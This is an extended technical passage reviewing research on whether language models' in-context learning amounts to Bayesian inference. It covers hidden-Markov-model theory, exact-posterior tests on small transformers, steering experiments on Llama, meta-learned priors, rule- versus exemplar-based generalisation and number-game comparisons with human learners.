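A prompt made of examples doesn't look much like ordinary text. A biography goes from a name to a nationality and then perhaps to an occupation, whereas the prompt about Einstein jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues' main contribution was to show that a model can infer the right concept despite such jumps.

In their mathematical setting, each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and produces a token from each. The document's concept sets the probabilities of these moves. A prompt consists of independent examples from one concept, separated by, for example, a new line. Each example provides evidence for the true concept, but the unnatural jumps between examples may favour a rival. Xie and colleagues proved that if the evidence within each example outweighs the possible distortion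 from the jumps for every rival concept, the rivals' posterior probabilities shrink exponentially as examples accumulate. The model's top answer then becomes the best possible one. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text for each jump. The inputs also provide evidence, since a list of names suggests biographies even before the first nationality appears.

The proof assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that the true concept is one of those in the data. To see how real networks behave, Xie and colleagues trained several on about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts, then tested them on prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a transformer with 4 layers (successive stages of computation) got 60 per cent of the answers right, and one with 16 layers got 85 per cent.

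A 4-layer transformer didn't learn from the examples if its training text came from a single concept, or if the prompt came from a concept absent from training. Both failures fit the theory, since a learner can't infer a concept outside its hypothesis space. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which fits less well because the order of independent examples carries no information about the concept. An ideal predictor of this artificial text might be somewhat sensitive to order, because it would not treat the examples as independent, but an effect this large is hard to explain that way.

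The theorem also describes what happens as the number of examples goes to infinity. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, extended the theory to limited numbers of examples and limited training. Their training prompts mix several types of task, such as linear and non-linear relationships between numbers, and they use squared error instead of log loss. The ideal predictor is still a posterior-weighted average. They split a network's expected error into its distance from this ideal predictor and the ideal predictor's own uncertainty about the task. More pretraining can reduce the distance, but only more examples in the prompt can reduce the uncertainty.

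They proved that the ideal predictor's uncertainty about the type of task falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each example favours the true type on average. A few examples can therefore be enough to identify a relationship as linear, but estimating its slope takes more. They also proved that a shift in the inputs between training and testing affects only how far the model is from the ideal predictor, and that this effect depends on the size of the shift. In their experiments, a small transformer tracked the ideal predictor closely. After a few examples, it did nearly as well as a predictor given the type of task in advance.

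Wakayama and Suzuki suggest that large language models train on so much text that their distance from the ideal predictor is close to zero. If they are right, a language model's errors on a prompt are just those a perfect Bayesian would make. This is the strongest form of the view, but their theorem doesn't establish it for real models. Their bound on the distance covers a simplified transformer that gives equal weight to every example, and it assumes that a small change to an example changes the ideal answer only slightly.

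### Networks tested against an exact posterior

For ordinary text, nobody can calculate the correct posterior to compare a model's answers with. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial tasks with known exact answers. One task uses a hidden one-to-one mapping from a set of 20 symbols to itself. The network is given some symbols with their partners and must predict the partner of a new one. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such mappings, and every training sequence uses a fresh one, so the network can't succeed by memorising them. A Bayesian learner would spread its probability evenly over the partners that have not appeared yet.

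A transformer with 2.7 million weights did almost exactly this. On average, the entropy of its predictions differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits. A plain feedforward network of the same size, trained the same way, was off by 1.85 bits, so the theorem does not guarantee that a particular network will reach the optimum.

In another task, the network had to follow a hidden Markov model as it moved between five hidden states. Its average error was below 0.0001 bits on sequences of the length it had trained on, and rose to 0.03 bits on sequences two and a half times as long, so it must have learned a procedure that still works reasonably well beyond its training length. But the extreme precision depends on the set-up, since a second transformer of about the same size, which the researchers had not optimised for this task, had an error of 0.05 bits.

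They also looked inside the network that learned the mappings. It is a transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of its input. In the first layer, attention was spread over many symbols, and by the last it had concentrated on those still possible. Removing any one of the six layers increased the error more than tenfold. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the network eliminates hypotheses layer by layer. The attention pattern supports this, but the increase in error is weaker evidence, because removing a layer could cause as much error in a network that computed its answer in some other way.

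The mapping task is also easier than the number of hypotheses suggests. A network can produce the exact posterior just by excluding the partners it has already seen and giving the rest equal probability, without favouring some concepts over others.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) added that preference. In half of its sequences, the mapping between 16 numbers was arbitrary, and in the other half it followed a rule. One such rule adds the same amount to every number, starting again from 0 after 15. Suppose the first pair maps 3 to 8. This pair has a probability of 1/16 under either kind of mapping, so it favours neither. If the rule holds, the amount must be 5, so 10 must map to 15. An arbitrary mapping would send 10 to 15 only one time in 15. Seeing that pair second therefore favours the rule by 15 to 1, and a third pair that fits raises the odds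 to 15 × 14, or 210 to 1. This is the size principle applied to whole classes of concepts, since the rule allows only 16 mappings and there are about 2 × 10^13 arbitrary ones.

The researchers tried several rules, first with fixed numbers and then with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence. When the rule depended on the order of the numbers, the sequence began with a key to the new meanings. The table gives the average error in bits for networks of about 2.8 million weights.

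| Rule that the network had to recognise | Fixed numbers | Meanings change every time |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers swap in pairs (if 3 goes to 8, then 8 goes to 3) | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Add a constant | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiply by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Multiply by one constant and add another | 1.11 | also failed |

The small transformers weighed a rule against an arbitrary mapping almost perfectly when they could recognise the rule by matching symbols, and fairly well when recognising it took one step of arithmetic on fixed numbers. They failed on the other tasks, and larger networks did no better. When meanings changed, a network with 316 million weights was still off by 1.17 bits on the rule that adds a constant. Making the network nine times larger did not improve performance on the rule with two constants.

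Changing what the symbols mean doesn't affect the exact posterior, so an ideal Bayesian learner would have done equally well in both columns. These failures are also evidence against the idea that more training will bring every model close to the ideal predictor. In one test, the researchers trained a 25-million-weight network for more than three times as long on sequences with changing meanings, and it didn't improve. They don't rule out that a different training method would succeed.

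### A preference for the simpler concept

A flexible concept can fit anything that a simpler one can, so a learner needs some reason to choose the simpler one. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether transformers choose it. They trained a transformer on random sequences of two kinds. In the simple kind, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last symbol, and in the complex kind they depend on the last three. The complex kind includes the simple kind as a special case, in which the two earlier symbols make no difference. The transformer's predictions for new sequences of the simple kind still matched the statistics of pairs of symbols, while those for the complex kind matched the statistics of runs of four.

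Bayes' rule explains this without any separate preference for simplicity. For a long sequence of T symbols from a vocabulary of V, the log likelihood of the kind that looks back s symbols is approximately

log p(X | s) ≈ (fit to the sequence) − [V^s (V − 1) / 2] log T.

The second term is a penalty for the number of probabilities the learner must estimate. With three symbols, looking back one step requires 6 probabilities and looking back three steps requires 54. For a sequence of 300 symbols, the penalties are about 17 and 154 in natural logarithms. If the sequence is of the simple kind, both kinds fit almost equally well, so the smaller penalty favours the simple kind by a wide margin. If the sequence is of the complex kind, the advantage in fit grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with log T, so a long enough sequence favours the complex kind.

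The transformer showed the same preference in a task about predicting a number from 10 or 20 features, where the simple rule uses only half of them. With enough examples to determine the simple rule but too few to determine the complex one, both rules could fit the examples perfectly, but the transformer's predictions were much closer to the simple rule's.

In a control experiment, a transformer trained only on complex sequences showed no preference for the simple kind, even when it saw a simple sequence. The preference therefore doesn't come from the transformer design alone. The log-loss argument predicts this result, because a learner whose training data contain only complex sequences should give the simple kind no weight in its prior.

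They also gave a large model, OpenAI's GPT-4, labelled strings of five to seven binary digits. The labels fitted two rules, one that copied the first digit and one that took the majority of three digits. On a new string for which the rules disagreed, GPT-4 tended to follow the first digit. It moved towards the majority rule when only that rule fitted the examples. This result is compatible with Bayesian inference but is only weak evidence for it. Both rules predict the labels perfectly, so the likelihood can't separate them, and the Bayesian explanation needs a prior that favours copying. GPT-4 might instead follow the first digit because copying is easier to compute.

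### Predicting a large model's behaviour

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a Bayesian model to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights. Their prompts gave Llama up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers consistent with a particular persona, such as someone interested in science, then asked whether a statement was something it would say. They measured how the probability of an answer consistent with the persona rose with the number of examples.

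Their Bayesian model has only two concepts, the persona and its absence. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of log odds, which are the logarithm of one concept's probability divided by the other's. The log odds after the examples are the log prior odds plus the evidence from the examples:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the log prior odds, N is the number of examples, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), which follows an S-shaped curve as the evidence grows.

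Earlier research found that language models gain less from each further example, roughly following a power law. If the nth example contributes an amount of evidence proportional to n^(−α), the total after N examples is roughly proportional to N^(1−α). For a learner that treats the examples as independent and gives each one full weight, α is 0 and the evidence grows in proportion to N. If α were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, four times as many examples would provide only about twice as much evidence.

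The discount should slow a model's switch from one concept to the other. If b is −4 and γ is 0.8, the persona starts with a probability of about 0.02. With no discount, the probability reaches one half after 5 examples and 0.98 after 10. With α at 0.5, reaching those values takes 25 and 100 examples. If language models discount evidence this way, they should still narrow a concept as similar examples accumulate, but more slowly than the size principle predicts.

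A discount can be sensible because neighbouring passages in ordinary text often repeat the same information, and a model that had learned this would give less weight to each further example. *Universal priors* (2026) offers another possible reason. A small transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian answer on its training tasks, but on inputs longer than those it had trained on, it behaved like a Bayesian learner that gives each observation less than full weight. Bigelow and colleagues don't derive the discount from either explanation. They include it because it is needed to fit the data, and they estimate α from the model's behaviour.

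They also changed the prior without changing the prompt. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the numbers inside one of the model's layers, in order to push the model towards or away from a concept. In their account, steering with strength m adds an amount a × m to the log odds, regardless of the examples:

log odds = a × m + b + γN^(1−α).

For each persona, the researchers fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to the model's behaviour at most steering strengths, then used them to predict its behaviour at the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour averaged 0.98 across five personas that the model rarely adopts without examples. It was 0.87 in a further test on mostly harmless personas that the model adopts more readily, including an interest in science or music. For a 70-billion-weight version of Llama, which needed fewer examples, the correlation was 0.98.

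The approach also worked on a task without personas, with a correlation of 0.96. The prompt contained sentences from financial news labelled as positive, neutral or negative in sentiment, but the researchers had swapped the labels. The model needed many more examples to learn the new meanings than it had needed for the personas, as one would expect if its prior strongly favoured the usual meanings.

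These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers tested the predictions on new steering strengths, not on new personas or new numbers of examples, and they already knew much of the curve from neighbouring strengths. They also fitted behaviour averaged over 100 random sets of examples, which hides how the model responds to any one prompt. Most accounts in which examples gradually move a model from one behaviour to another would predict an S-shaped curve, and four adjustable numbers make the curve quite flexible. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar curve to a language model that learns the structure of a network of connections from its prompt, but leaves open whether the model infers that structure or copies recent tokens.

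The way steering and examples combine is stronger evidence. If steering changes the prior and examples add evidence, their effects should add in log odds, so a given amount of steering should replace a predictable number of examples. The Bayesian model's predictions of how many examples would make the persona more likely than not had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers. The predictions held only for moderate steering. With very strong steering, the language model's answers drifted towards chance, however many examples the prompt contained.

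### Do the results carry over to large models?

The evidence for exact Bayesian inference comes from small networks trained only on the task being tested. Agarwal and colleagues consider it an open question whether large models trained on ordinary text work the same way. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem about hidden Markov models doesn't cover arbitrary natural-language prompts. A network's Bayesian response to a prompt also doesn't show that training updates its weights by Bayes' rule, a distinction that matters for fine-tuning.

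Dalal and colleagues gave the task with swapped pairs to five commercial models, all since superseded. With more examples, the models generally became more certain and moved towards the right rule, but they were far less accurate than the small transformer. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the rule a probability that differed from the correct value by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.004 for the small transformer. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was 0.50, so it hardly distinguished between the rule and an arbitrary mapping.

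The comparison isn't quite fair to the commercial models. For some of them, the researchers could see only the five most probable answers, and for others they had to estimate the probabilities from 20 samples. The small transformer had also learned from its training data that half of the mappings follow the rule, whereas the researchers told the commercial models only that the mapping was one-to-one. A perfect Bayesian learner that started out believing such rules were rare would also have scored badly.

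The result also depended on how the models answered. GPT-4o's most probable next token was correct 21 per cent of the time, but when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, its final answer was correct only 9 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give about 6 per cent. The model's written reasoning included the rule that no two numbers could share a partner, but not the rule that the pairs swapped. A model can therefore show signs of Bayesian inference in its token probabilities without being able to use it in its reasoning.

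Another difficulty is that developers also train widely used models to follow instructions and avoid certain kinds of answer, and the log-loss argument doesn't cover that training. Such models may still behave much like Bayesian learners, as the results with Llama suggest, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in a prompt, so those beliefs may not be consistent enough to count as a posterior.

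Researchers can calculate the exact posterior for a small network because they chose the prior when they made the training data. For a large model, they have to estimate the prior from the behaviour they want to explain, as Bigelow and colleagues did with b. They can therefore adjust the prior to fit that behaviour, a freedom critics also objected to in Bayesian models of people.

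## The case that models generalise by other means

A good fit to a Bayesian model doesn't show that a language model weighs hypotheses. The language model might instead build rules in another way, use mechanisms it learned in training rather than a prior, or judge new cases by their similarity to examples. Each view has supporters and experimental evidence.

### Learning what makes an object "wudsy"

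In one rule-learning game, people see a few coloured shapes and say which are "wudsy". They then learn the right answers and try again with another set. The rule may concern an object's own features, as in "blue or small", or compare it with the others, as in "the only blue object in the set". In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models a text version of this game with 112 rules. Piantadosi and others had tested people on the same rules in 2016, with about 22 people for each list of objects.

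The best existing account of people's answers was a Bayesian model called a probabilistic language of thought. Its hypotheses are the rules that can be built from a fixed set of logical parts, such as "and", "not" and "all", and it assigns higher prior probability to shorter rules.

Loo and colleagues first tested whether language models could learn the rules. On the last quarter of the objects, people got 84 per cent right, as did Gemma, a Google model with 7 billion weights. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 81 per cent. GPT-4 did better than people on the 34 rules about an object's own features (99 per cent against 93) and worse on the 78 rules that compare objects (74 per cent against 79).

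In the second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule as well as label the objects. Its labels agreed with its stated rule about 96 per cent of the time, so the statements describe its behaviour well. But the stated rules often differed from the Bayesian model's. On the 34 easier rules, GPT-4's final statement matched the true rule 44 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the Bayesian model's most probable rule. On the comparative rules, GPT-4's statement never matched, while the Bayesian model's rule matched 23 per cent of the time. GPT-4 tended to string together descriptions of the objects labelled "wudsy" so far. When the true rule was "one of the smallest", it offered "large, or a medium triangle, or a small rectangle or triangle", which fitted only 35 per cent of the labels it had seen.

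The third experiment compared the models with people object by object. Because the Bayesian model had been fitted to human answers, Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on human answers too. On new lists of objects, the tuned Gemma explained 85 per cent of the variance in people's answers and fitted them better than the Bayesian model did. A version tuned on the correct answers got 93 per cent of the objects right but explained only 58 per cent of the variance. The close fit therefore depends on matching people's mistakes as well as their correct answers.

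Finally, Loo and colleagues left 20 of the rules out of the tuning, and Gemma fitted people's answers to those rules just as well. But it didn't get better at a rule about the majority colour, an idea that appears in none of the 112 rules. They think the tuning mostly changed how much weight Gemma gave to concepts it already had, which a Bayesian would call a change in its prior.

The better fit is less impressive because the tuning adjusted about 2 per cent of Gemma's weights, well over 100 million numbers, which gave Gemma far more freedom than the Bayesian model to match people. Without tuning, the resemblance is weaker. Loo and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4 explained only about 42 per cent of the variance. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 2 learned six kinds of category from a prompt, but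 the kinds it had most trouble with were not the ones that people find hardest. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that people readily extended a new verb by its grammatical form even when they attached no meaning to it, and that language models generalised in clearly different ways.

The Bayesian model and GPT-4 differ on what kind of rule a learner ends up with, and this difference is testable. Suppose a set contains a medium triangle and two large circles. A learner with the rule "one of the smallest" will call the triangle wudsy, while a learner with a list of features will do so only if the list includes medium triangles. Nobody knows which kind of rule people use here, because participants in the original study described their rules too vaguely.

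These results are evidence against one particular prior and hypothesis space more than against Bayes' rule, so language models may still be Bayesian. Loo and colleagues leave open whether the models use different logical parts, a different way of choosing between rules, or both. A Bayesian learner whose prior favoured long lists of features would state rules much like GPT-4's.

### A prior or a mechanism?

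Another way to test whether a network can have a Bayesian prior is to try to give it one. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, using formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One such language is AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They started from the Bayesian learner in Yang and Piantadosi's *One model for the learning of language* (2022), whose prior favours languages with short definitions. They then drew thousands of languages at random from a similar prior, so simple ones came up more often.

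They then put a network through meta-learning, which is training that makes later learning easier. In each round, they copied the network, trained the copy on some strings from one language, and tested it on other strings from that language. They used the copy's errors to adjust the starting weights of the original network, so that the next copy would learn better. If θ stands for the starting weights and α for the size of a training step, the method looks for the θ that minimises

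Σ L_test(θ − α∇L_train(θ)), summed over the sampled languages.

The expression in brackets gives the weights after one step of training on a language, and L_test is the loss on that language's other strings. The procedure discards what each copy learned about its language and keeps only the improved starting weights.

On 56 new languages, the meta-trained network learned from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian learner. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. McCoy and Griffiths also trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, far too much text for the Bayesian learner to process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The meta-trained network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. With smaller networks and 1/32 of the text, the gap was wider (51.2 against 57.4), as expected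 if the difference came from a prior.

*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applied the method to concepts such as "green or triangle". It compared the network with people who had learned two categories from 9 labelled objects and then judged all 16 possible objects. The network explained 95 per cent of the variance in people's answers, and the Bayesian model that supplied its prior explained 98 per cent. The same network without meta-learning gave every object the same probability and so explained none of the variance, which makes it a weak baseline.

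Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, agree that meta-learning helps but dispute the reason. They think the network acquires mechanisms useful for many languages, such as a counter. A network needs to count to recognise aaabbb as a string with equally many a's and b's, but it can recognise ababab without counting.

The researchers tested the two explanations in three ways. They first created 5,000 languages and meta-trained some networks mainly on the simple ones and others mainly on the complex ones. If networks take on the prior behind their training languages, the second group should have learned to prefer complex languages and so generalised badly from a few strings. But both groups did about equally well.

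Next, they meta-trained networks on a single language, changing which symbols stood for which letters in every round. Training on one language could help with learning others as much as training on all 5,000, even though a prior concentrated on one language should be of no use for this. The language had to require something like counting, and languages that needed no such mechanism gave little or no benefit.

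The earlier tests used LSTMs, an older design than the transformer. LSTMs read a string one symbol at a time and can count. In the third test, Goodale and colleagues replaced them with GRUs, a similar design that can't count, and meta-training no longer helped.

These experiments make it hard to believe that the networks copied the prior the researchers sampled from, but they don't show that the networks have no prior. A network that starts with a counter will learn counting languages from fewer examples, which is itself a preference for some hypotheses over others. Goodale and colleagues acknowledge an earlier mathematical result that this kind of meta-learning can be interpreted as estimating a prior, but object that this prior needn't be the one the researchers intended. Their evidence is limited because they didn't look inside the networks for counters and their "complex" training languages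 were only moderately complex. It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to large language models, because McCoy and Griffiths found that their method worked less well on transformers.

Well and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object to calling the starting weights a prior. A prior is a distribution over many hypotheses that continues to constrain a learner as evidence comes in, whereas starting weights are a single point that the network can move away from with further training. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to about 55 passes, the loss on the training strings kept falling while the loss on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with a large variety of strings. A Bayesian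 learner wouldn't get worse by going over the same examples again, because its posterior depends on what the examples are, not on how many times it goes over them.

They also tested how far the network could count. They trained it on 1,000 strings of a's followed by equally many b's, with at most 16 of each. It correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 of each letter, and failed at every length above that. With 100,000 training strings, the limit was 45. Yang and Piantadosi's learner found the rule itself, which works at any length. McCoy and Griffiths had missed this difference because their measure covered only the 25 most common strings.

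The network generalised to more than twice the length it had seen. Its failures added almost nothing to its training loss, since only about one string in five million from this language has more than 38 of each letter. A network can therefore have a low loss on typical strings even if it has learned a different concept from the intended one.

### Similarity to examples or a rule

A network might also extend a concept without inferring a rule or acquiring anything like a counter. An exemplar-based learner compares each new item with earlier examples across all their features, whereas a rule-based learner uses only the few features that determine the label.

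A single well-chosen test item can distinguish a rule-based learner from an exemplar-based one. Suppose a learner is shown a red circle and a red square, each called a "dax", and a blue square called a "wug", and must then name a blue circle. A rule-based learner answers "wug", because colour alone accounts for all three labels. An exemplar-based learner is equally likely to give either answer, because the blue circle has the same shape as one dax and the same colour as the wug.

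Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, adapted this test from *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021). They found that small transformers trained on artificial data always followed the rule when they had learned the labels in training, but split their answers evenly, as an exemplar-based learner would, when the examples were in the prompt.

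Chan and colleagues also gave the test to language models, with words for the colours and shapes. A model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule when the examples were in its prompt. Smaller models did so less, and one with 1 billion weights behaved like an exemplar-based learner. They suggest that training on ordinary text favours rule-following, but that only larger models pick this up. To support this, they trained a small transformer on sequences that required a rule, and it then also followed the rule in prompts. Today's models are much more capable than those of 2022, so the trend suggests that they rely more on rules. However, the trend comes from only three sizes of model.

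More recent work has found both kinds of behaviour in one network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes small transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, each with its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. With few processes in the set, a transformer identified which of them had produced a new sequence and predicted from that stored process. With many, it estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself, so it could also handle new processes. With an intermediate number, it first learned to generalise and then, with more training, switched to the stored processes. The log-loss argument explains this final behaviour, since the best predictor for the training data uses only the processes that occur in it, but it doesn't explain why the transformer generalised first.

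Similarity can even operate on whole prompts. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies kernel regression, which predicts the answer to a new prompt from its similarity to prompts in the training data. The task is to work out a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. If such a simple method can learn from a prompt, a model's ability to do so is weak evidence that it has inferred a concept.

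Failing to follow a rule isn't necessarily a defect. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that people often depart from rules when they use language, so a model that does the same may be generalising as people do. Vera's results with images suggest that similarity alone may not account for people's judgements either.

### Does Bayes describe the problem or the mechanism?

Bayesians can reply to all these rivals that a counter or a store of examples could be how a network approximates the Bayesian answer. This reply draws on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what a good solution looks like, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry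 out the procedure. As McCoy and Griffiths explain, Bayesian models usually belong to the computational level, while neural networks mostly belong to the algorithmic one.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) apply the same distinction to an older dispute about whether minds work with symbols such as logical rules. They argue that symbols remain useful for describing the problems that people and networks solve, and that networks give an increasingly complete account of how people solve them.

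Critics can object that this makes the Bayesian claim too easy to defend. If any mechanism can count as an approximation to Bayes' rule, the claim that a model is Bayesian is worth making only when it rules out some behaviour. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that supporters of neural-network models of the mind have questioned whether many aspects of behaviour can be explained by a problem they solve.

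The blue circle shows how hard it can be to tell a Bayesian learner from an exemplar-based one. Suppose a Bayesian learner considers two hypotheses, that all blue things are wugs and that only blue squares are. Both fit the three labelled examples equally well, so the learner's answer depends on its prior. If the first hypothesis starts out ten times as plausible as the second, the probability that the blue circle is a wug is 0.91. If the two start out equally plausible, the probability is 0.5, which is the answer that was supposed to identify an exemplar-based learner.

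A further example separates the Bayesian learner from the exemplar-based one. If a blue triangle also turns out to be a wug, this Bayesian learner rules out the hypothesis about blue squares and becomes certain that the blue circle is a wug. An exemplar-based learner that weights each shared feature equally now has two wugs that match the circle's colour and one dax that matches its shape, so its probability rises only to two thirds. The Bayesian claim can therefore be tested once someone fixes the hypotheses and the prior and then adds evidence. Griffiths and colleagues also call for more diagnostic tasks, and for comparisons of errors and uncertainty as well as accuracy.

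### Four points on which the views differ

The first disagreement is about whether a concept narrows as similar examples accumulate. The size principle predicts that it will, whereas adding up similarities gives no reason to expect narrowing.

The views also differ on whether to expect a model's beliefs to be coherent. A Bayesian learner's answers all come from one posterior, so they must be consistent with each other. In the number game, for example, it can't give a 60 per cent probability that the concept is "even numbers" and only a 40 per cent probability that 12 belongs to the concept. A model that uses different mechanisms for different questions could easily give both answers.

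A Bayesian learner gains evidence from more independent examples, but nothing from going over the same ones again. In a network, repeated training on the same examples keeps changing the weights, and can turn a model that generalises into one that relies on memorised examples.

Finally, the views predict different behaviour far from the training cases, where *LECAT* (2026) considers language models underexplored. A Bayesian learner that is nearly certain of a concept extends it to every member, however little that member resembles the examples. A model that generalises by similarity should apply the concept less as cases become less like the examples, so a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples should misbehave most in situations close to them. A model that relies on a learned mechanism should extend the concept only as far as the mechanism works, just as the LSTM's counting failed after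 38 letters of each kind.

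## Do models narrow a concept as examples accumulate?

Several research groups have given language models the number game, usually with much the same instructions people received. As it sees more examples, a model that follows the size principle should increasingly favour the rule that covers the fewest numbers while still fitting the examples.

### Five models on numbers and cities

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They compared the models' answers with those that Bigelow and Piantadosi had collected from 606 people and published in 2016. Each set of examples contained one to four numbers, and about 12 people judged each number from 1 to 100. Padmanabhan and colleagues kept the 146 sets that fit at least two of the 33 arithmetical rules, because a learner can't prefer the smaller rule if only one fits. They also made a version with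 500 cities and 18 rules, such as "cities in Africa" and "capital cities". It has 181 sets of examples but no human answers.

They scored the models by comparing the items each one accepted with the members of each fitting rule. The measure of agreement is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (accepted items that belong to the rule) / (accepted items + members of the rule).

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if nothing overlaps. The researchers recorded how often the smallest rule that fit the examples scored highest, and its score. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, a model that accepts exactly the powers of two scores 1 on that rule. A model that accepts every number scores 0.13 on the powers of two and 0.67 on the even numbers, so its answers count as closer to the larger rule.

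When asked directly, the models showed little narrowing. In most cases their answers matched the smallest rule no better than random answers would, and extra examples didn't help. GPT-4o improved slightly with three and four examples. Llama-3-8B said "yes" to 85 per cent of the questions about numbers, compared with 24 per cent for people.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether individual numbers were even, square and so on, its average F1 score was 0.98, so ignorance of arithmetic doesn't explain its result. Mistral-7B scored only 0.38, so it may simply not have known enough about the numbers.

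The researchers then tried two other prompts. One included two worked examples that gave a reason for the answer, such as that all the numbers were divisible by 3. The other listed the relevant properties of every example and of the number in question. With the properties listed, GPT-4o came close to human behaviour on both measures. The weaker models improved less consistently. The table shows how often each model said "yes" in the number game.

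| Model | Asked directly | Worked examples | Properties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that language models can show the suspicious coincidence effect if something guides them to the right hypotheses. The comparison with the Bayesian learner is reasonable, since that learner is also given its hypothesis space. But with a list of properties, a model could use another strategy and accept a number only if it has every property the examples share. This strategy would accept only 16 after seeing 16 alone, and every power of two except 1 after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64. Its agreement with the smallest rule would therefore rise with more examples, although it never compares the sizes of rules.

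The scoring has a similar weakness. A model that accepts only the examples always scores highest on the smallest fitting rule, because that rule has the fewest members for it to miss. In the powers-of-two case, its score on the smallest rule would rise from 0.40 after the first example to 0.73 after the fourth, even though it has not generalised at all. A model that rarely answers "yes" can therefore appear to follow the size principle. The number sets have another problem: the sets of one number are not the beginnings of the sets of four, so they differ in more than length. The city game avoids this second problem by using the first one, two and three cities of each list of four.

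### A model that stayed with the single example

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) found the opposite tendency in OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model that reasons before it answers. They tested it on all 255 sets in the human dataset, asking about every number from 1 to 100 for each set and repeating the questions ten times.

After a single example, such as 15, 10 or 43, o1-mini accepted little else. People and the Bayesian model also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that fit the same rule as the example. With two or three examples, o1-mini began to generalise, mostly by rules. With four, it was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

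Bazigaran and Sohn measured how close two patterns of answers were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They also compared several versions of the Bayesian model to see which best described each kind of learner.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.36 | 0.56 |
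| Weight of rules and noise fitted to the data | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Most probable hypothesis only, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Smallest fitting hypothesis, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The maximum-likelihood version described o1-mini best and people worst. It leaves out the prior and selects the hypothesis that makes the examples most probable, which under strong sampling is always the smallest hypothesis that fits them.

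Bazigaran and Sohn's hypothesis space includes every interval between 1 and 100, including those with a single number. After one example, 16, the hypothesis "only 16" has a likelihood of 1, a two-number interval containing 16 has 1/2, and "powers of four" has 1/4. A maximum-likelihood learner therefore picks "only 16" and rejects every other number.

The learner has to generalise after the second example because no single number fits both 60 and 80. It chooses the rule "numbers ending in zero" because only 10 numbers fit that rule, whereas the interval from 60 to 80 contains 21.

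The full Bayesian model avoids this mistake because of its prior, which spreads half of the probability over 33 rules and half over 5,050 intervals. "Powers of four" therefore starts out about 150 times as plausible as "only 16", and is still 38 times as plausible after the example. o1-mini behaved as if it applied the size principle without a prior to counter it.

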